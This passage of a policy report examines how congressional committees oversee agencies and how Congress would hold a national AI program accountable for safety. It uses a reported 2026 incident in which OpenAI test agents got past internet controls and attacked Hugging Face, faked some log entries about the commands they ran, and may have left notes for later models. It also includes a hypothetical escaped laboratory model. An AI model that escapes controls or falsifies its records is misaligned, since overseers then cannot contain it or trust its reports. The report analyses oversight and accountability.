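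Better auditing does not solve the problem. If the GAO became much better at testing AI models, each test would be worth more to every committee, but each committee would still consider only its own benefit when deciding whether to request one. The range of costs at which committees do too little would widen. At some point, a second committee would stop requesting its own test because the first committee's test would probably succeed. The two committees could then be worse off than when the tests were slightly less reliable and both requested one. Gailmard finds a similar problem with making oversight a larger part of each committee's job, which raises the value of an audit to the other committee as well.

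Gailmard suggests that committees could trade oversight duties for other favors, or that party leaders could make them do their share. He also suggests that Congress may have greatly expanded committee staff in 1946 partly to make oversight easier. House rules provide a modest form of coordination by requiring every standing committee to plan its oversight at the start of each Congress. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Authorization and Oversight Plans for All House Committees* (2025) collects these plans, so a committee can see which subjects nobody is covering and which it can safely leave to others.

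*Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson 2017) argues that adding overseers leads them to shirk and lets intelligence agencies "forum shop" by taking a matter to whichever overseer is likely to give the answer they want. A national AI program under the NSA, for example, could seek approval from the Armed Services Committees for a project that the intelligence committees disliked. Forum shopping works only if the friendlier committee has enough authority to protect the agency, and it would fail if the intelligence committees could block the project's funding.

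### An illustration with more committees

Gailmard's model covers at most two committees. A simpler game, the volunteer's dilemma, can show what happens with more. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Suppose a program has a hidden fault that any investigation would find. Every committee gains 1 unit if any of them finds it, and each committee that investigates loses 0.3 units. If only one committee oversees the program, it will always investigate.

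Suppose N identical committees each decide separately and at random whether to investigate. A committee will leave its choice to chance only if investigating and waiting are equally good. Investigating gives it 0.7 for certain. Waiting gives it 1 if another committee investigates and 0 otherwise. The two are equal when the chance that none of the other N − 1 committees investigates is 0.3. Each committee therefore stays idle with probability 0.3^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that at least one of the N committees investigates is 1 − 0.3^(N/(N−1)).

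The chance that at least one committee investigates is 91 percent with two committees, 78 percent with five and 74 percent with ten. Each committee investigates 70 percent of the time when there are two, but only about one time in eight when there are ten.

The result reverses if every committee always investigates but can miss the fault. If each finds it with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7^N. That is 30 percent with one committee, 51 percent with two and 83 percent with five. Each additional committee may catch what the others missed, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma one investigation was enough and additional committees only gave each one more reason to wait.

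Real committees probably face some of both problems. Suppose an investigation finds the fault 30 percent of the time and costs 0.1 units, and committees can again leave the work to others. With up to four committees, all of them investigate, because each still has a better than 10 percent chance of being the only one to find the fault. A fifth committee lowers that chance to about 7 percent, below the cost, so each committee investigates only some of the time. The chance of finding the fault is then 1 − (1/3)^(N/(N−1)), which falls slowly as the number of committees, N, rises.

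| Number of committees | Any investigation finds the fault, but committees may wait | Every committee investigates, with a 30% chance of finding the fault | Committees may wait, and an investigation has a 30% chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| 5 | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| 10 | 74% | 97% | 70% |

Four is the best number of committees in the last column, but the costs are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. More generally, additional committees help while investigations are cheap and unreliable, but start to hurt once each committee can reasonably expect the others to find the problem.

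The weakest assumption in the table is that the committees are independent. If all five rely on the same briefing from the agency, they will probably miss the same things and may do little better than one committee. They would come much closer to the 83 percent if each had its own engineers or heard different witnesses.

The waiting problem also depends on committees sharing what they learn. Gailmard assumes that they share everything, which is reasonable for public hearings but not for classified ones. If the intelligence committees could not tell House Science what they had found, House Science would have little reason to wait for them. It would have to investigate for itself, provided it knew there was something to investigate. A chair who expects to become famous for exposing a dangerous AI system may investigate regardless of what other committees do. And if the chamber's leaders make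 one committee responsible for a subject, that committee can't assume another will act.

### What federal executives reported

Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, looked for the effect of additional committees by surveying federal executives about their work in 2007 and 2008. Of the 6,690 executives they contacted, 2,225, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least part of the survey.

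In the survey, executives rated how much influence the White House, congressional committees and other groups had over policy decisions in their agency. The researchers subtracted each executive's score for the committees from the score for the White House, so the result could range from −4 (Congress dominated completely) to +4 (the White House dominated completely). Executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from six answers between "0" and "9+". The most common answer was three or four.

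Agencies overseen by more committees reported more White House influence relative to Congress. Each step up the committee scale, such as from one or two committees to three or four, was associated with a shift of 0.22 toward the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference between an agency with no active committees and one with nine or more was about the same as Congress dropping from "a good bit" of influence to "some" while the White House stayed at "a good bit". The 0.22 estimate is based on 95 agencies and has a standard error of 0.11, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

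The researchers also compared executives within the same agency, who may deal with different committees. At the Defense Department, executives in politically prominent offices such as the Missile Defense Agency reported seven or eight committees on average, while executives in less visible offices such as the Defense Logistics Agency reported three or four. The estimated effect within agencies was smaller, at 0.07 to 0.09 per step, but more precise.

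The same pattern could have other causes. Complicated agencies might attract more committees and also be harder for Congress to control, or the agencies that interest committees might also interest presidents more. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for both possibilities and for the political leanings of agencies and individual executives.

Another possible explanation is that committees were reacting to the White House, rushing to oversee agencies it had started to dominate. But executives who reported growing White House involvement did not report more committees overseeing their agencies, and chamber rules largely fix committee jurisdictions in the short term. This evidence makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because committees could have started overseeing some agencies years earlier.

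The survey gives some clues about why more committees might weaken Congress. In 30 agencies with enough respondents, career executives named an average of 11 different committees, from 3 at the National Labor Relations Board to 21 at the Agriculture Department. In 25 of the 30, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency and at least one was more conservative. Almost any attempt to change such an agency's policy would therefore have annoyed some committee.

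But when the researchers included both the number of committees and the spread of their political views, only the number predicted White House influence. They called this finding speculative because they had little data, but it fits Gailmard's argument that committees can lose control even when they agree.

Party leaders did not seem to solve the problem. The researchers also asked about the influence of congressional Democrats, who controlled both chambers, and found that it declined relative to the White House's in much the same way as the committees' influence did.

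The study is limited because it measures what executives believed about influence, not what their agencies did. Clinton and colleagues argue that an executive would know if an agency changed a plan because it expected a committee to object, even though such a change leaves no public record for outsiders to see. They found no clear partisan difference between the people who answered the survey and those who didn't, but only a third answered.

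The survey also covers only one Congress, in which Democrats controlled both chambers under a Republican president in his second term. This makes it weaker evidence for a general rule about American government, but its findings are unusually relevant to the next Congress, which will begin on 3 January 2027 with the same arrangement.

The number of committees mattered less than some other features of an agency. Executives at independent commissions, which have more legal protection from the president than ordinary departments, reported far more congressional influence than other executives did. The difference was 0.78, more than three times the effect of one step in the number of committees. If Congress wants more influence over a regulator of AI companies, making the regulator an independent commission might help more than reducing the number of committees that oversee it.

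Clinton and colleagues measured Congress's influence over an agency's policy as a whole, relative to the White House's. They do not claim that Congress is powerless over agencies with many overseers. Members might still get much of what they want on particular matters, such as a grant for the district or the correction of a specific mistake.

### Rival committees and the effect of hearings

In *The Congressional Competition for Control of Delegated Power*, DeShazo and Freeman (2003) described Congress as a collection of rivals who use oversight to compete for control of the power it has delegated to agencies. They argued that committee members sometimes defy the majority's wishes instead of enforcing them, and they were less worried about committees that do too little.

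Suppose Congress required strict tests of frontier AI models by law, but members of one committee had large data centers in their districts and used hearings to press the testing agency for quick approvals. The agency might gradually become more lenient than the full Congress intended. Another committee could press for stricter testing, but the agency's policy would then depend on which committee pressed harder.

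Feinstein argued that the full House or Senate limits how far a committee can go when its views differ from the chamber's. The committee can hold a hearing by itself, but if the agency ignores it, only Congress can change the law. A hearing also draws attention to its subject, and the chamber might respond with a law that the committee dislikes. In his data, committees held fewer hearings when their preferences were further from their chamber's. An unrepresentative committee may therefore do more harm by neglecting an agency than by pushing it around.

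One argument for overlapping jurisdictions is that a single committee may be friendlier to the industry than the House as a whole. If such a committee alone oversaw the AI testing agency, it might avoid a hearing on a serious failure because the hearing could lead to a stricter law. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had some of this problem. If three committees shared oversight, there would be a better chance that at least one would want the hearing.

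Feinstein offers this as an implication of his results, and it is plausible. But he found that unrepresentative committees hold fewer hearings, not that agencies with more committees behave better.

His evidence on the effects of hearings is more direct. He collected 14,431 "infractions" by federal agencies between 1991 and 2012 from inspector general reports, the GAO's lists of major challenges, and newspaper editorials. For each one, he checked whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year and whether it appeared again the following year. Infractions that received a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur than similar ones that didn't. Among infractions that the sources mentioned only once in a year, 33 percent recurred without a hearing and 25 percent recurred with one.

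After people died in accidents involving defective Firestone tires, Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring the federal highway safety agency to collect data from manufacturers on accident claims. The agency fell behind. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the delay in January 2002, and members of a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee did the same at a hearing the next month. The agency finished the first phase of the data collection system nine months later and issued the first recall based on it in 2004.

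Members at the same hearing also complained about a late rule on tire-pressure warnings, but the hearing did not fix that problem. The agency published a weak version that June, a federal court threw it out, and the agency was still working on a replacement in September 2004.

The main difficulty with Feinstein's estimate is that committees choose their hearings. A chair who wants credit for a success might pick problems that an agency would soon fix even without a hearing. Feinstein adjusted for the political preferences of committees and agencies and for how much newspaper coverage a problem received, but no such adjustment can fully account for a chair's private judgment. His measure also treats a problem as solved if his sources stop mentioning it, but newspapers and inspectors sometimes stop reporting problems that remain unsolved.

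The estimate is also less certain for narrower groups of infractions. For the most politically prominent ones, the reduction was 14.6 percent, which was not quite statistically significant.

Ban and Hill (2023), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, found a similar effect with a different measure, improper payments by agencies to contractors and clients. Congress has tried to reduce these payments since the early 2000s, and the study found that they declined after hearings on them. Payment figures are harder to dispute than newspaper coverage of a problem, but improper payments are also unusually easy for a committee to understand, and a dangerous capability in an AI model would be much harder to count.

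Both studies look at hearings, but Congress also uses letters, phone calls, reports and private briefings. Selin and Moore (2023) found in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees the executive branch more often and in more ways than scholars had considered. If so, some of the infractions that Feinstein counted as ignored may have received attention in private, which would make hearings look less effective than they are. The committees in Clinton and colleagues' survey may also have done a good deal of oversight that their hearing records would not show.

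An agency's design also affects how closely Congress watches it. Feinstein (2017), in *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence*, found that agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation receive more attention from congressional overseers. A national AI program under a White House official who did not need confirmation might therefore receive less attention, even if many committees had some jurisdiction over it.

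These results are compatible. A hearing may get an agency to finish an overdue database even if the president has more say than Congress over how aggressively the agency regulates. A single committee can demand the database, but changing the agency's general policy usually takes a new law or a condition on its funding, and Congress may need the agreement of each additional committee with a stake.

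### The Department of Homeland Security

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 by merging all or part of 22 existing agencies, many of which already had committees that knew them well. The department now includes the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the airport screeners of the Transportation Security Administration, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 expected divided oversight to cause problems. Its 2004 report urged Congress to create "a single, principal point of oversight and review for homeland security", with one permanent committee in each chamber, both with nonpartisan staff.

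Congress only partly followed the advice. The House created a permanent Committee on Homeland Security in January 2005, and House Rule X gives it "overall homeland security policy" and the general management of the department. But the same rule leaves immigration policy with Judiciary, customs revenue with Ways and Means, and the Coast Guard with Transportation and Infrastructure. The Senate assigned homeland security to its existing Governmental Affairs Committee but left out even more of the department's work, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Transportation Security Administration.

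A committee can examine an agency that falls mainly under another committee's jurisdiction. On 3 February 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on how Coast Guard units fight drug traffickers at sea, according to POPVOX, a service that tracks congressional committees. The subcommittee could justify its interest on security grounds, although another committee has primary jurisdiction over the Coast Guard.

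Clinton and colleagues cite a July 2010 National Public Radio report for the best-known figure, that 108 committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security. After the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, the 9/11 Commission's leaders, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, told Congress that overlapping jurisdictions had left oversight "in an unsatisfactory state". A 2008 *New York Times* editorial had called the arrangement "a comedy that invites a fresh national tragedy".

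The number 108 can mislead because it includes every committee and subcommittee with some jurisdiction over the department, and one full committee can account for several of them. Department executives who answered the survey reported only seven or eight active committees on average. That was still among the highest figures for any agency, but it is much closer to what officials ordinarily experience. A Coast Guard manager might never meet the staff of the committee that handles immigration, while the department's Secretary could have to deal with every committee.

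In 1993, before the Department of Homeland Security existed, a joint committee on reorganizing Congress considered matching committee jurisdictions to the structure of the executive branch. It decided against this, partly because it thought the executive branch was badly organized and should be reorganized first. Creating the department was that kind of reorganization, but Congress still left much of the old division of committee jurisdictions in place.

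Clinton and colleagues think members have good reasons to keep oversight divided. The Department of Homeland Security hands out security grants and disaster relief, and members help constituents with visas. A seat on a committee with even a small claim to the department may give a member better access to the officials who make these decisions. Members whose committees lost their share of oversight would clearly be worse off, while the benefit of more coherent oversight would go to Congress as a whole. Committees in Gailmard's model neglect audits for much the same reason.

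Each chamber's Appropriations Committee has a Homeland Security subcommittee, and the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security* page lists the Department of Homeland Security as the House subcommittee's whole jurisdiction. Congress therefore already has something like a single point of oversight for the department's budget. Appropriators can refuse money for a policy without persuading the committees that oversee the Coast Guard or immigration, which makes it harder to argue that the department's 108 overseers have left Congress unable to control it.

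Critics say divided oversight weakens Congress's control and wastes officials' time. The second complaint is plausible. If each of the 108 panels asked for one briefing every three months, the department would have to give 432 a year, or between one and two every working day. Some briefings could serve several committees at once, which would reduce that number. Officials would also need time to prepare for hearings. Hostile hearings can lower an agency's morale, though friendlier attention from Congress can raise it.

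The extra work of answering several committees does not prove that Congress has lost control of an agency. Officials who spend half their week answering Congress might be very responsive to it, or they might be handling so many small requests that no committee gets a serious answer to a large one.

The survey supports the claim of lost control, but only indirectly. Agencies with more overseers tended to report less congressional influence relative to the White House, and the Department of Homeland Security had more overseers than almost any other agency. The department was also central to President George W. Bush's agenda, so his White House would probably have been heavily involved in it even if only two committees had overseen it. Clinton and colleagues adjusted for presidential priorities across all agencies, but a correlation across 95 agencies can't show why any one of them behaved as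 it did.

A better test would follow a single agency through the merger. The Coast Guard moved from the Transportation Department to Homeland Security in 2003. Its existing committees in both chambers kept their jurisdiction, the House Homeland Security Committee gained some, and the Coast Guard still rescued sailors and patrolled the same waters. If it became slower to fix problems after hearings, that would be fairly good evidence that Congress's control had weakened. Feinstein's data on infractions cover 1991 to 2012, about a decade on either side of the move, so they might allow a rough version of this comparison.

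The department's many overseers probably make it harder for Congress to agree on what the department should do, which leaves the president more room to decide. There is less evidence at present that they cause Congress to miss problems. Neither the survey nor the commission leaders' complaint shows that Congress learns less about the department's faults because so many committees oversee it.

A national AI program spread over several departments could end up with many overseers in the same way, since each department has its own committees. It would also start at a disadvantage to Homeland Security, because neither chamber has a committee with general authority over AI.

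## Who would hold a national AI program to account for safety?

An agency could do exactly what Congress wanted and still have a dangerous accident that nobody in Congress heard about. Holding a program accountable for safety takes four steps. Someone records a hazard, someone outside the program learns of it, that outsider can demand a correction or a halt, and someone is eventually held responsible for the outcome, perhaps by losing a job or a contract.

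Oversight of past programs has failed at different steps. Hanford's neighbors did not learn for about forty years that the site had released radioactive iodine. Senator Rockefeller learned of the NSA's surveillance but never demanded a change.

A committee that demands a program's logs can't assume they are accurate, because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can fake entries. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later examined part of the record. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked entries that misrepresented which commands the agents had run. METR considered the faking small-scale.

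If a program's staff notice only half of its serious hazards and no victims report the rest, no number of committees can hold the program to account for more than half of them.

### One escaped model under three agencies

In the earlier example, a federal laboratory's AI model escapes during a test and disrupts computers at an Ohio hospital. Suppose it escapes on a Monday night. The laboratory's software flags odd traffic on Tuesday, but nobody reads the alert until Friday. By then the hospital's staff have been working on paper for three days.

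The hospital might be the first to report the attack, since it can call the FBI without asking the laboratory. If the model copied patient records, the hospital would have up to 60 days under federal privacy rules to tell the patients. But the hospital would probably not know who had attacked it.

If the laboratory were at Oak Ridge, the contractor running it would have to report the incident to the Energy Department under the department's own orders, probably within hours. Congress would hear later, under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which requires an agency to notify it of a "major" security incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred. The notice goes to the House Oversight, Homeland Security and Science committees, the Senate Homeland Security and Commerce committees, and the agency's own authorizing and appropriations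 committees.

That is a wide audience, but the deadline for notifying it runs from when the agency reaches its conclusion. If the laboratory took three weeks to trace the hospital's trouble to its own model, Congress might not hear about it for four weeks. The agency also decides whether the incident is major. Lawyers could argue that the law protects the government's computers, which were working normally, and that all the damage was in Ohio.

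The same law covers the Defense Department, though how it applies to classified systems is less clear. Two laws written for the Pentagon fit this accident badly. The 48-hour rule on sensitive cyber operations covers only those that the military intended to affect a foreign country or terrorist group. The other law requires the Secretary to promptly report security failures that he thinks are likely to do significant harm to national security, but it is about compromised secrets. If the laboratory were a waived program, no law would clearly entitle the dozen or so members of Congress who knew about it to be told of an accident.

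The Pentagon's rules may not help much. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* cites a Defense Department information center that knew of no official government policy specifically on AI agents. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had recorded more than 12,000 cyber incidents since 2015 but could not always show that it had told the right leaders about the critical ones.

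If the CIA ran the program, the National Security Act would require it to tell the two intelligence committees about any "significant intelligence failure" and to report any illegal intelligence activity promptly. The Act sets no deadline in days for either. The CIA might argue that testing software is research, so an accident during a test is not an intelligence failure. It might also argue that nobody broke the law. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators in September that autonomous systems fit poorly with criminal statutes that depend on human intent (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

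| | Energy, civilian laboratory | Defense | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees the agency must tell | At least seven, if it considers the incident major | The same, on paper; the defense committees if the incident compromised secrets | Intelligence, if it was a significant failure or illegal |
| Deadline | Seven days after the agency reaches that conclusion | Seven days, or "promptly" for compromised secrets | No fixed number of days |
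| Would the public learn? | Probably | Perhaps, through the hospital | Probably not |
| Committees with the most leverage | House Science, House Energy and Commerce, Energy and Water appropriators | Armed Services, Defense appropriators | Intelligence, Defense appropriators |
| No clear duty to report | An escape that does little damage | The same, and an accident in a waived program | The same, and research that the CIA does not treat as intelligence |

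No federal statute appears to require an agency to notify Congress solely because an AI model escaped a test. Existing reporting duties depend on the damage, the secrets involved or the agency's view of the law. Congress would be least likely to hear about an escape that hurt nobody, although that would be the least harmful warning a program could get.

No committee could stop the tests on that Friday. Under the *Chadha* ruling, a committee can't order a halt by its own vote, and passing a law would take weeks at best. A chair could phone the Secretary and threaten a hearing, and a senator could delay a nominee. Appropriators could make the strongest threat, because the agency may need their goodwill within months. Everyone who could turn the system off that day would work for the executive branch or its contractor.

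The Energy Department has one advantage in enforcing safety, because it can publicly penalize the company that runs a laboratory. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The department cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for that year by about 90 percent and later put the contract up for competition. A CIA laboratory with government staff would have no contractor to penalize in this way.

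### Inspectors general and auditors

Some oversight does not depend on a committee chair taking an interest. Every department that might lead a national AI program has an inspector general, who can open an investigation without a request and can recommend a halt but not order one. An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send the report to Congress.

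The independence of inspectors general varies by agency. The Energy Secretary has no general power to stop an inspector general's inquiry. The Defense Secretary can block one on certain national security grounds, but Congress must receive notice within 30 days. The CIA director can also block one, and has seven days to explain the reasons to the intelligence committees. A president can remove any inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including those at Energy and Defense, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

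The GAO works for Congress, so a president can't dismiss its staff. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them, except for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. The GAO would therefore be a strong check on a program run by the Energy Department but a weak one on a program run by the CIA.

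Auditing is also slow. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that the chatbot audit requested by Senator Maggie Hassan ran from December 2025 to October 2026, with the tests in the spring. The auditors consulted experts and visited sites to check whether the chatbots' attack plans were accurate, which makes their report much more useful than a quick demonstration. But OpenAI and its competitors replaced several of their leading models during those months. An audit like this can find a weakness in how a program tests its models, but it is too slow to catch a particular model before that model does harm.

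### Employees who report a hazard

The laboratory's own staff would know about the unread alert before any auditor did. Their legal protection depends heavily on who employs them.

Oak Ridge staff work for a contractor, and federal law protects contractor employees who disclose evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to a member of Congress, an inspector general or the GAO, among others. If the contractor fires them for doing so, they can complain to the inspector general and eventually sue. The requirement that the danger be "specific" could leave some warnings unprotected. An engineer who reports that a model has disrupted a hospital clearly qualifies, but one who reports that the next model will probably escape too might not.

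Neither that law nor the similar one for Defense Department contractors covers contractors for intelligence agencies. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee normally takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees, so Congress might not hear of it until three weeks after the complaint. The employee can also approach the committees directly, but only after telling the agency and following its instructions on how to do so securely.

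In 2019 that procedure nearly failed. An intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. But the acting DNI withheld it after the Justice Department advised him that it did not meet the legal definition. The committees got it only after weeks of public argument.

The definition also excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". If an engineer thinks a model needs two more weeks of testing and the director thinks it is ready, the director could call the engineer's warning a difference of opinion, even though it may be the most useful warning an AI program could produce. Congress has prohibited reprisals against intelligence employees since 2014 and intelligence contractors since 2018, but it leaves enforcement mostly to the executive branch, so someone who loses a job or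 a clearance generally can't sue the agency over it.

### Reporting duties in pending bills

The AI bills before Congress, including Rep. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, would mostly make companies report to the government. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI urged Congress to adopt incident-reporting rules and independent assessments. The Super Intelligence Force's planned warning system would also send information from companies to the executive branch. None of these proposals clearly covers a hazard that an agency discovers in its own model.

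The NDAA would be the easiest place to add a duty to report accidents promptly. Congress usually attaches the annual intelligence authorization to it, so one bill could cover the Pentagon, the nuclear weapons agency and the CIA. But the November dispute over AI in the fiscal 2027 bill was mostly about chip exports. The previous year's NDAA required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, with a report due to the defense committees at the end of January 2027. That report is supposed to look ahead at future systems, so it would not replace prompt notice of accidents.

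A reporting provision could be short, but it would have to define escapes to include harmless ones, name the committees to be notified, and set a deadline that runs from the first alert. The 48-hour rule on military cyber operations shows that the Pentagon can work to such a deadline.

### What Congress did after the Hugging Face attack

The July attack gives some evidence of how Congress responds when an AI system escapes. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. The agents had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test. Chris Painter, METR's president, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

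Members of Congress first asked for private conversations. On 31 July the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House Homeland Security subcommittee jointly requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). OpenAI's chief executive was due to meet Senator Mark Warner that same week, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). The House Science Committee also had a briefing on an AI agent incident, and House Science Committee Republicans list a statement about it by then-chair Brian Babin, dated 15 September. Briefings may have informed these members well, but they left little that anyone else could check.

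On 10 August Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked for answers within two weeks. Rep. Casar's office (2026) posted the questions, which included how often models had reached the internet without permission, whether a model had left notes to help later models escape, and which internal rules decide when OpenAI tells the government about an incident. Casar also led a request to Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings with the chief executives. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, Democrats were in the minority and could not compel either the answers or the hearings.

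OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late and without the logs. It told the members that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). In a response released on 2 September, Rep. Casar listed nine matters still unanswered, including whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the attack (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

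According to Casar's response, agents first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May, and OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued. If so, OpenAI's systems had recorded the hazard well before Hugging Face announced the attack. MeriTalk notes that METR did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behavior, so the software may have raised an alert that nobody understood.

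On 9 September two senators opened separate inquiries. Josh Hawley, as chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, sent 16 questions due on 1 October. Richard Blumenthal sent seven, due on 24 September (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). Both were troubled by the limits on the outside investigation, in which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. Hawley wrote that the researchers could not query the model behind 95 percent of the agents' attack activity. Blumenthal, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed access to data covering only one week.

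Within a month, Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar all asked OpenAI for a full account of earlier escapes. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) describes Hawley's request as covering every incident since the company's founding. OpenAI does not seem to have given a complete public answer.

Hawley held a public hearing on 30 September. His subcommittee is named for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so its claim to oversee frontier AI is weak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and published accounts mention no subpoena for him. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told the senators that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in a way that people could not fully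 understand, and that they had no reliable way to monitor it. His testimony was probably the most useful result of the congressional response, because it showed the problem of unreadable records to members who might write a reporting law.

Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models. OpenAI's spokesman answered the senators' inquiries by pointing to the detailed report the company had already published. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a September letter in which ten House members of both parties said Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents". The House was about to recess until after the November elections.

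Most of the legal pressure on AI companies came from outside Congress. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena for OpenAI's records, according to finanzen.at's *Kalifornien zwingt OpenAI zur Herausgabe von Hugging-Face-Akten* (5 October 2026). On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a defective environment and misled the public, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

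By early December Congress had passed no law in response, and no committee appeared to have published findings. Mother Jones had predicted in September that the Senate inquiry would be a mild concession to public opposition and would not lead to meaningful regulation, which looks about right so far. The next test will be in January, when Hassan, who is due to chair the full committee above Hawley's subcommittee, plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks.

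### If the agents had belonged to the government

Many of the outsiders who put pressure on OpenAI would have less power over a federal program. The Federal Trade Commission does not regulate other agencies. A state generally can't enforce its consumer laws against the federal government unless Congress agrees. People harmed by a federal model could sue the government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment, and the government could ask a court to exclude secret evidence. OpenAI gave METR access partly because OpenAI's reputation was suffering. An agency with a classified program could refuse access on the grounds that METR's researchers lacked clearances.

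Congress would, however, have more power over an agency than it had over OpenAI. The Secretary of Energy needs money from Congress every year and would find it much harder than Altman did to decline a hearing. The GAO could demand the logs, and the inspector general would already have a right to them. Casar couldn't find out whether OpenAI had told any agency about the attack, but for a serious federal incident the law would at least name some committees that should have been told.

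The victim's role would change most. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own network and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so Congress didn't depend on OpenAI to learn that something had happened. An Ohio hospital could also announce an attack, but if the FBI traced it to a secret laboratory, the government could classify that finding, and the hospital might never learn who was responsible.

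Luck also played a part in what Congress knew by September, much of which came from METR, from journalists and from researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on an abandoned German website. A government model that escaped only into other government networks would leave nothing for outsiders to find.

### Whether more committees would help

Having many places to raise an alarm largely worked after the Hugging Face attack. Casar got a written reply to his questions even though his party controlled no committee. Hawley's subcommittee held a useful hearing despite its weak claim to jurisdiction, much as John Glenn investigated the nuclear weapons plants from a committee that did not write their budget. If one committee had held sole jurisdiction and its chair had preferred to leave OpenAI alone, the hearing might not have happened.

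Committees readily wrote letters, which took little effort. But no committee is known to have issued a subpoena for the logs or hired specialists to examine them, and the only outside technical review came from a nonprofit on OpenAI's terms. Gailmard's model would predict roughly this if each committee left the more demanding work to the others. But party politics might explain it just as well. Republicans controlled every committee, and President Trump was calling fears about AI a "hoax". If Democratic chairs also stop at letters and hearings in 2027, the division of responsibility will look like the more likely cause.

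Committees also tend to watch their own agency's share of a problem. The departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense share the classified testing that Trump ordered in June. Andy Ogles, then chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, promised to watch closely how Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency did its part, according to Hendrix (2026) in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. That was proper, since his panel oversees that agency. But if two departments each assumed the other had checked the results, a model could pass a flawed test, and a committee watching only one of them might miss the error.

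The atomic program is the better evidence on whether a committee would defend an agency it funds, and it is not encouraging. Neither the joint committee nor the Armed Services Committees after it took the lead on safety at the weapons plants. The attack on Hugging Face can't answer the question, because no committee funds OpenAI. A national AI program would bring jobs and data centers to particular districts, and their members would probably seek seats on the committees that wrote its law.

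More committees would therefore help most if the program were public and the hazard easy to understand. The number matters much less for a classified program, because only the two or three committees in each chamber that authorized and funded it would be told anything. A law requiring every notice of an escape to go to at least one committee with no stake in the program would improve on that. The seven-day rule for major incidents already requires notice to two such committees, House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security, but it lets the agency decide which incidents are major.

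## Would a single committee for AI do better?

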